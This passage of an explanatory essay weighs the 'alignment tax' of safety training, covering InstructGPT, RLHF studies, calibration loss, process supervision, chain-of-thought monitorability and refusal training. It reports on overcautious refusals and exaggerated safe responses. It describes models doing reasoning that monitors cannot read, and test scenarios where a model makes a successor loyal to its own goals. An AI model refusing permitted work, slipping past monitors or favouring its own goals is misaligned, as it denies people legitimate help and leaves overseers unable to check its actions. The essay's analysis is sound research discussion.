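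The remaining losses mattered little to most of OpenAI's customers. About 57% of their prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, the tasks most public tests measure. Customers who wanted translations might reasonably have stayed with GPT-3, but there can't have been many of them.

The training also took little computation compared with pretraining. The final run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, so the added computation was under 2%. Leike's rough guess of 5–20%, from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, is much higher because it counts the whole development tax, from salaries to software, as a share of everything OpenAI had spent on developing GPT-3. The higher figure better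 estimates what a first attempt costs a company, while the lower one is closer to the cost of repeating the procedure once the data and software exist. Both are small compared with the cost of a model more than 100 times larger, which OpenAI would have needed to please the same customers without alignment training.

### Tests at different model sizes

A few months before InstructGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a simpler method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Without changing the models, they put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each request, made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

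On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, though changing the format of the questions affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

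Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a stronger intervention at the same company. They used RLHF to make models both helpful and harmless, then compared them with raw models on seven tests: Lambada, HellaSwag, the trivia quiz TriviaQA, the broad academic exam MMLU, and three sets of science questions. The smaller models lost accuracy, which they called a severe alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher on average than their raw versions without examples in the prompt, and about the same with them. Bai and colleagues called these gains alignment bonuses, and gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms the abilities of large models.

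The difference between results with and without examples in the prompt suggests where the gain came from. A raw model often needs examples before it gives the right kind of answer. If examples alone let it match the RLHF model, then RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use. That is still commercially valuable, because most people don't want to write examples every time they ask a question, but it is a smaller benefit than "alignment improves capabilities" implies.

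The coding results are similar. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with extra training on Python, using feedback that included almost no code. Programming scores fell in small models but rose in large ones, so in the large models, training on ordinary conversation had improved a skill it barely covered. The gains were modest, and a code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF models when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained faulty code, the RLHF models had no advantage.

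The large models improved on six of the seven tests but not on TriviaQA. It asks for isolated facts and isn't multiple choice, so understanding the question better does little to help a model that cannot recall the answer. Recent experiments have found larger losses on the same kind of question.

It is also uncertain whether size explains why the small models lost and the large ones gained. Bai and colleagues pointed out that all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models, unlike the largest one, therefore learned from comparisons of answers they would rarely have produced. This mismatch may explain some of their tax.

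The claim that the tax shrinks as models grow still depends heavily on these two papers. In his October 2026 review of how alignment changes with model size, Canale reports that the tax shrinks within the model families studied, but his evidence comes from Askell and Bai and their colleagues. He lists the Lambada loss as an exception because it did not depend on size.

Newer models do not clearly follow the pattern. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared raw and finished versions of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models with 1 and 4 billion parameters gained 3.0 and 1.9 points from the later training, while those with 12 and 27 billion lost 2.6 and 1.6, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found. Scores for three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 changed by less than a point either way. A developer's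 data and methods may well matter more than the size of the model.

### What a comparison with the raw model can't show

All of these experiments use the raw model as the baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. For InstructGPT that effect was very small, because Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first during training when a request was potentially harmful. They left training the model to refuse for later work, and wrote that InstructGPT follows instructions in most cases even if that could lead to harm.

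In tests for toxic language, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. The two were about equal with no such instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. The training had made the model more obedient, which made it safer or more dangerous depending on the instruction.

InstructGPT was therefore closer to a helpful-only model than to one that refuses harmful requests. Its results are strong evidence that a controllability measure can improve a model enough to justify the effort, because a small amount of extra training produced answers that people liked much better. The model seldom refused anything, so the results don't show whether the same is true of training models to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that a model which follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

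Bai and colleagues did train their models to be harmless, and found that harmlessness conflicted with helpfulness. But their seven tests can't measure how much helpfulness was lost to this training, because they again compare the trained models with the raw model, and because science and trivia questions rarely prompt refusals.

### A method adopted for safety alone

Customers find instruction-following useful whether or not they care about safety. A method they have no reason to ask for is a harder test of the claim, and *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) describes one. The researchers generated millions of documents, including news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

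The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. A raw model trained without the extra documents chose the bad action in 45% of cases, and one trained with them did so in 9%. On questions from sources for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The effect persisted after the usual later training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt telling both models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

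This method had an alignment tax. After identical later training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills, and the model with the extra documents averaged 45%. Instruction-following did not change, but accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on simple science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions of physical common sense. Models that received the documents only near the end of pretraining averaged 47%. Adding the documents in just the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After the later training, those models made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13%.

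The comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because the two models differ in little except the safety measure. But each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained only one of each, and a 2-point difference could be partly luck. They also suspect that almost any addition would have lowered the scores, because the original text came from a collection that its makers had tuned to do well on several of the same tests. The models are also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting well in a real situation.

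Even so, the result narrows the claim of a negative tax. Alignment pretraining is a controllability measure, since it doesn't deliberately remove any ability, but it did not raise the model's scores. The gains in the earlier experiments seem to have come from teaching models to do what customers were already asking for, and a controllability measure that guards against rarer dangers may not bring such gains. Alignment pretraining may still be worth the loss of 2 to 4 points if the improvement in behavior holds up in larger models.

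### Forgetting

Researchers usually attribute lower test scores after alignment training to forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters, so an update that improves one skill can damage others. This explains why Ouyang and colleagues could undo much of the damage by continuing to train on pretraining text. Bai and colleagues suggested that forgetting also explains why large models did better, since earlier research had found that they forget less.

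Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracked individual questions through nearly 30 cases of further training. It counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the training and wrongly afterward, and as gained if the reverse happened.

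Some of these changes are luck, because the tests are multiple choice. If a model answers a share a of k-option questions correctly, its wrong answers imply that it also guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1). The forgetting expected from chance is the share of lucky guesses before training multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, and 12% of its answers go from right to wrong. Lucky guesses made up 0.3/3, or 10%, of its answers before training, and 30% of those should be wrong after training. Chance accounts for 3 of the 12 points, so the model forgot about 9% of the material even though its average did not change.

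By this measure, training raw models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved substantially. Larger models forgot less, which supports the older finding about size better than the Gemma results do. Harmon and colleagues also found much less forgetting than they had expected from earlier research.

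Harmon and colleagues doubt that all of the losses are real forgetting. Some models with specialized training still had the knowledge but failed because they no longer answered in the required form. One trained on code might answer a question about an American president and then add a program, sometimes with the answer buried inside. Harmon and colleagues also think that many of the gains came from following the test's instructions better. This matters less to a customer than to a scientist, because an answer that is hard to get out of a model is worth little to the customer even if the model has the knowledge.

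Further training tends to make models forget, whatever the training is for. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained models on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic and tested their other abilities. When models learned from example answers, those that improved more on the new task forgot more of the old ones. The tests of old abilities included safety, because later training often weakens that too. A helpful-only model would therefore forget much of the same material as a model that is also harmless, so the losses on DROP or translation should not be attributed to safety training.

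### Confidence and variety

The early experiments mostly measured the quality of answers, with less attention to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To calculate the standard measure, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right on half of them has an error of 0.40.

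Post-training made calibration much worse in all seven pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that Hu and colleagues compared on MMLU-Pro. Calibration errors were between 0.02 and 0.07 before post-training and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. Accuracy barely changed, but confidence rose sharply. On a test of very hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

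*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models outright how confident they were, with and without the chat format, and found that the instruction-tuned models were still significantly worse calibrated than the raw ones. This suggests that neither the chat format nor the practice of reading confidence from the probabilities a model gives to its words fully explains the gap.

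*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of accuracy. The study tested five pairs of raw and finished models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and a similar collection, PopQA. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, and wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. The chat format caused some of this, but three of the finished models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the raw ones when given the same plain prompts.

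This would matter to a company that lets a model answer alone when it is confident and sends the other questions to a person. The raw version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers with at least 95% confidence, and 97% of them were right. The finished version gave 6,908, and 74% were right. Asking the same question several times and looking for disagreement would not help much, because the finished models repeated about two-thirds of their confident errors on every attempt.

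Calling this loss of calibration an alignment tax is odd, because alignment was supposed to include calibration. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and their definition of honesty includes being right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence. By that standard, alignment training made the models better aligned in some ways and worse in others. InstructGPT's lower rate of making things up does not contradict this, because it was measured on tasks where the input contained the facts.

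The loss of calibration is probably at least partly avoidable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to what developers measure. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so training toward higher scores rewards guessing. Huang and colleagues trained one model with a limit on how strongly it could come to favor one answer over another. It made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with the standard method and did no worse on general reasoning tests. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that a simple rescaling of confidence after training removed 88% of the calibration error. Rescaling can make a model less confident overall, but it can't by itself show which of two equally confident answers is wrong.

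Aligned models also give less varied answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) had raw and aligned versions of Llama 3 answer the same open-ended requests several times, and counted how many answers differed in meaning. The aligned model's answers were better than the raw model's but more alike. Most customers would prefer the better answers, but the lack of variety hurts people who want many different ideas or who use disagreement between answers as a warning sign.

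Hu and colleagues used merging, which means averaging the parameters of the raw and finished models, to recover some of what was lost. For the two largest Gemma models, the best mixture scored more than 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the finished model and was better calibrated. A mixture of the raw and finished Llama 3.1 scored higher than either model on the hard science questions and cut the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.065. Merging worked less well for Harmon and colleagues. In two of their three cases, adding even a little of the earlier model made the later one worse. They merged models with specialized training in code or reasoning, whose parameters may have changed too much from the originals for averaging to work.

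Merging also loses some of the safety gains. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the mixture came closer to the raw model, though no mixture was less safe than the raw model. They warned developers to repeat their safety tests before releasing a merged model, which adds work to a repair that otherwise takes very little.

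## Experiments with reasoning that people can check

Some controllability measures make a model's work easier to check, for instance by having the model write out its reasoning in steps that a person can follow. This may help customers as well as safety researchers, because written steps can reveal a mistake in a tax return or a plan to cause harm. The best-known evidence that such measures have a negative alignment tax comes from a mathematics experiment that OpenAI published in 2023.

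### Rewarding each step

Suppose a model has to multiply 16 by 25. A good solution works out that 16 × 20 = 320 and 16 × 5 = 80, then adds them to get 400. A second solution contains two mistakes, 16 × 20 = 300 and 16 × 5 = 100, which happen to cancel, so it also ends at 400. A third has both products right but adds them to get 410.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so the second solution scores as well as the first, and the third fails. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the second solution loses credit at its first line, and the third earns credit for every step except the addition. The difference matters for safety because a model trained only on outcomes can learn to reach good results by methods its developer would not have approved.

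Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two kinds of feedback. They started with the base version of GPT-4, trained it further on mathematical text, and taught it to write solutions one step per line. They then trained separate reward models to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. For process supervision, they hired people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Applicants first labeled 30 trial solutions, and the team rejected anyone whose labels matched the researchers' labels less than 75% of the time.

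The labelers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had made at least one mistake in rating each of them. In tests on smaller models, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. Outcome supervision needed no human labelers, because a computer compared the final answers with the answer key.

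The step-trained reward model scores a solution by estimating the chance that each step is correct and multiplying the estimates, so one doubtful step is enough to give a long solution a low score. If the model gives the three lines of the 410 solution chances of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the score is about 0.29.

In the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. For comparison, Lightman and colleagues also took a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. They also used questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions to each. The model could not have memorized these questions, because they came out after OpenAI collected GPT-4's pretraining text. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions with the right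 answer.

| Test | Step-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 contests | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |

Process supervision did better than outcome supervision on every test. On MATH, it cut the share of wrong answers by about a fifth, from 27.6% to 21.8%. On the three AP examinations, the outcome-trained model did worse than a simple vote among the solutions. But process supervision's advantage on MATH grew with the number of solutions to choose from, and few customers would pay for 1,860 attempts at one question, so the gain in an ordinary product would probably be smaller.

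The comparison was also uneven, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on models pretrained with about 200 times less computation. The large step-trained reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and the small reward models all learned from the same solutions, with only the labels differing. Process supervision again gave better results, whatever the amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label that locates the first error is much more informative than one that only marks the attempt as wrong.

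### A bonus with the labor left out

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, added "at least in the math domain". Both documents say that nobody knew how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics.

In Leike's terms, this is a negative performance tax, but the development tax was positive because people had to label the steps, while a computer could check the answers. Lightman and colleagues tried to keep the comparison fair by having most labelers stop at the first mistake. Marking that mistake takes hardly any extra work if a person already has to read the solution to judge it, but with an answer key nobody has to read the solution.

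An earlier experiment makes the labor of labeling steps look more important. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics and found about the same final accuracy, though process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of feedback, since in their own results a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. A developer with an answer key can get a lot of outcome supervision for almost nothing, so whether it should pay for step labels depends on how much the last few points of accuracy are worth, which neither experiment measured.

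A reader of the LessWrong post of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* made a different objection, that the experiment measured a gain in capability and its link to safety was only an analogy. This is largely right. OpenAI did not use the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show whether process supervision would have made that model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. Uesato and colleagues provide some direct evidence, having found that process supervision reduced the number of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. That is an improvement in reliability, but it is far from showing that a model won't pursue a harmful plan.

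### What developers chose instead

Process supervision has not replaced outcome supervision, as it should have if its benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, write that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards, even though these give no credit for the correct steps in a failed solution. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers usually train a model first to imitate long written solutions, then reward it for results that a computer can verify.

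Cost is one reason. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers math problems with images, describes human step labels as high-quality but slow, expensive and hard to collect in large numbers, especially when the labelers must be experts. Researchers have therefore looked for automatic substitutes. In a common one, the model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 2 of 10 attempts that start from "16 × 20 = 300" reach the right answer, 400, that step scores 0.2.

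This is much cheaper, but it changes what the label means. A person judges whether the step itself is correct, while the automatic method estimates whether the step tends to lead to a correct result. A wrong step may therefore score 0.9 if the model usually corrects the error two lines later. A developer can keep much of the gain in accuracy this way but lose human approval of the reasoning, which is what interested safety researchers. Liu and colleagues also describe the scores of step-trained reward models as often noisy and hard to evaluate.

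AE Studio drew a more favorable conclusion from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024. It called o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and alignment, and cited a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way. Without confirmation, o1 is not evidence for the method. Even with confirmation, the cause of the improvement would be uncertain, because a new model differs from its predecessors in many ways. Resistance to jailbreaks is also a poor test of this claim, since it does not depend on whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

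### Reading the reasoning of current models

A model trained on outcomes can still write out its reasoning. Models solve multi-step problems better when they write down the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, so developers encouraged them to do so. For a few years, this gave safety researchers readable reasoning as a by-product. A second AI system, the monitor, can read the chain of thought along with the model's actions and raise an alarm before any harm is done. A model's monitorability is how reliably such checks can reveal what it is doing.

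This was a bonus in the full sense, because the more capable system was also easier to check. But nobody had designed it to last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a new opportunity that might be fragile. They warned that monitors would still miss some misbehavior, and asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect monitorability.

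The bonus depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. A person who multiplies 16 by 25 mentally leaves no working to inspect, and models are getting better at solving problems this way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

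Developers have found the same trend in their own models. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier versions, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes lower monitorability than earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests. AISI's full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

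The cause seems to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two properties that make a model harder to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Some changes in architecture let a model do more without written reasoning, and so does lower perplexity, the standard measure of success in pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's researchers call both properties imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

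draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources and found the same strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. A correlation does not prove that one causes the other, though a causal link is easy to believe here, because a model that predicts text better has presumably learned to do more work internally before each word. If it is causal, a developer cannot avoid this loss of monitorability merely by being careful. It would have to give up some of the improvement in pretraining, or find a way to offset the effect later.

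The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. By November OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this ability. The effect of training after pretraining may therefore depend on the kind of training.

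### The monitorability tax

A developer can still choose a more readable system and use more computation to make up for any lost performance. The monitorability tax is the extra computation needed to match the less readable system. Based on OpenAI's March results, one possible approach is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model uses 4 units of computation per fragment of text and solves a typical task in 500 fragments, for a total of 2,000 units. A smaller model uses 1 unit per fragment but has to write 3,000 fragments to do equally well, for a total of 3,000 units. The smaller model produces six times as much reasoning to inspect, but the alignment tax is 50% more computation. Its customers may also wait longer. On the hardest tasks, it may never match the large model however long it reasons, in which case the tax can't be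 measured in computation.

OpenAI had to pay for InstructGPT's alignment training only once, but a monitorability tax like this applies to every request. In the invented example, a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have to spend another $500 million a year, and the extra spending would grow with its number of customers. Even a 5% tax would add $50 million a year.

Training may be a more efficient way to get reasoning that people can check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method uses mutual information, which measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reading the model's reasoning removes the whole bit if the reasoning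 always reveals the answer, and none of it if the reasoning is unrelated to the answer.

The method needs no human labels and no monitor during training, which keeps the development tax down. It also avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and all three improved. On models with no such damage, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. One of the three damaged models had been through training that compressed its reasoning, which a developer might do to save money. If restoring readability also makes the reasoning longer again, the developer loses some of that saving on every request.

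Readable reasoning also has returns to set against these costs. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If it lost monitorability, it would have to build something else. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI is investing more in other methods but has no promising replacement yet. Readable reasoning may also help engineers find out why a product failed. In the earlier test for when a measure pays, keeping monitorability counts as a saving on other safeguards, and finding the cause of a failure helps avoid losses.

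A developer could still reasonably decide, on commercial grounds, not to pay for reasoning that people can check. The computing cost is certain and immediate, while the accidents that monitoring would prevent may never happen, or may mostly harm other people. Customers notice a slow or expensive answer, but most will never read the reasoning behind it. Competition adds to the pressure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. There would be little need for such a warning if readable systems were also the most profitable ones. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report it. According to Constantin, a code of practice in the European Union turns that request into a filing to the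 EU's AI Office. The filing doesn't cover the computing cost, but it lets outsiders see which companies are cutting their spending on monitorability.

### When easier checking makes a better model

Checking a model's reasoning improves the model when it gives the developer information that would be harder to get another way. Step labels did so in 2023, though an answer key supplied part of the same information without any human labelling. A legal opinion or a research plan has no answer key, so somebody has to read it to judge it, and marking the first bad step would add little work. Lightman and colleagues expected more complex fields to be like this. Process supervision may therefore have a better chance of paying for itself there than in mathematics, if experts can agree on which steps are bad.

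Readable reasoning pays for itself when the model cannot do the task as well without writing. Earlier models could not solve a mathematics problem that takes a student 20 minutes unless they wrote out their working, so a customer who wanted the answer paid for the reasoning anyway. Astra can solve many such problems without written reasoning, so somebody must now decide whether to pay extra for it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that would take long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend toward solving problems without written reasoning will reverse by itself.

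## Experiments that isolate training to refuse

To measure what a model loses by learning to refuse, researchers have to separate harmlessness training from helpfulness training. Bai and colleagues, whose large RLHF models improved on most standard tests, collected separate data for each. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, workers tried to make the model use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of two answers. The researchers then treated the other answer as the better one.

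The researchers trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, with 42,000 comparisons in every mixture. Guessing would match people's preferences half the time, but models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than that on the other kind. A score below chance means that what a model learned from one kind of data is reliably wrong on the other. For example, a reward model that has learned only that people like clear, complete answers will prefer the clearer of two plans for robbing a bank. One that has learned only to avoid harm will probably prefer an evasive answer to a useful one.

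Reward models that learned from both kinds of data could handle both, and larger ones had less trouble. In a further test, Bai and colleagues changed how much harmlessness counted in the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). The researchers suggested that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones and so can apply a different standard to each. These figures measure how well a reward model judges answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how helpful an assistant trained on its scores would be.

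Large reward models also trained on data about the quality of summaries learned to judge summaries without losing accuracy on helpfulness or harmlessness. Training for helpfulness conflicted with training for harmlessness but not with training for another useful skill, which supports the distinction between controllability measures and capability-limiting ones.

Bai and colleagues also compared helpful-only assistants with ones trained to be both helpful and harmless. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Workers generally rated them as more helpful, but the order reversed when the models were compared with professional writers. Workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, against 51% for the helpful-only model. The writers' prompts were mostly easy and seldom touched on anything dangerous. On everyday requests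 like these, any loss from harmlessness training was apparently too small to detect.

### Why refusals crowd out better answers

Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because it is easy to score well on harmlessness. "I can't answer that" is a nearly perfect response to every harmful request, so a model only has to learn which requests are harmful. Being helpful is harder, because the model has to know the subject, understand what the person wants and write a good answer.

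Another of their experiments shows that a few examples can be enough to recognize harmful requests. They built a detector that read the internal activity of the 52-billion-parameter model and gave it ten examples of harmful prompts. When shown a harmful prompt and an ordinary request for help, the detector rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

When one model trains on both rewards, it can learn to earn the easier one first. In the early runs, harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the human data while helpfulness still had room to improve. The workers made this worse by always picking the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explained the problem and tried to talk the person out of it.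 They partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best response instead of the worst. Some of the tax came from how they had collected the data, which a developer could avoid.

### The cost to reasoning

The largest losses in any of these experiments appear in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two versions of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, each for five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals. One version was trained on short refusals, in which the model's reasoning was always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" The other was trained on reasoned refusals from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection in which a model thinks at length about a request before it declines.

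The table gives percentage scores on contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), along with the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
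| With short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals harmed the model's reasoning much less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers. The development tax was trivial, since the training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips.

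Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other 32-billion-parameter models, using only GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. With reasoned refusals, a model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point, but it still answered 42% of the harmful questions, down from 51%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points without becoming safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

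These results contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who trained two reasoning models on their collection and reported that it improved safety while preserving performance on six mathematics and coding tests. Both findings may be correct for the models involved. The reasoning in the collection came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that examples in a style the model already uses do less damage, which would explain the 1-point loss. Huang and colleagues also used only part of the collection, consisting entirely of harmful requests. The AIME test has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is only three more wrong answers, though scores also fell on the two larger tests.

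The loss from short refusals probably overstates how much learning to refuse hurts a model's mathematics. Five passes over 1,000 copies of the same six-word thought also teach the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt its mathematics whatever the examples were about. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts. Short thinking also affects safety by itself. Jiang and colleagues found that forcing models to skip their reasoning made them safer without any training, and worked better than the alternatives they tried. Forcing models to think for much longer also made them safer, but every answer then took much more computation.

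The experiment also added safety training last, with no mathematics mixed in to maintain the model's reasoning. Developers have known since InstructGPT that mixing in other training data limits such losses, and DeepSeek described the last stage of training its R1 model as improving harmlessness while also refining reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, and they caution that reinforcement learning might give different results.

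Their measure of harm is also broad. One of their example questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word. Refusing to answer counts as a gain in safety, though a customer translating a film script could reasonably call the refusal a fault.

### Removing the part of an update that harms reasoning

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* deals with forgetting inside the training procedure. For each training step, the method calculates which part would damage other abilities and removes it. For an imaginary model with only two parameters, the calculation goes like this:

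1. Find the step that the safety examples call for. Suppose it raises the first parameter by 2 and the second by 1, or (2, 1).
2. Find the step that would improve reasoning, using a few reasoning examples. Suppose it is (−1, 1).
3. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. The negative total means that the safety step would make reasoning worse.
4. Divide this total by the squared length of the reasoning step, which is 1 + 1 = 2, to get −0.5. Subtract −0.5 times the reasoning step from the safety step. The result is (1.5, 1.5).
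5. Check the new step against the reasoning step: 1.5 × (−1) + 1.5 × 1 = 0. A small step in this direction leaves reasoning unchanged.

The new step keeps 90% of the original step's immediate effect on safety. The guarantee holds only for very small steps because the directions change as the model changes. Errors build up over a long training run, so the researchers recalculated the directions every few steps. They protected two abilities, helpfulness and truthfulness, and needed only 100 to 200 examples of each.

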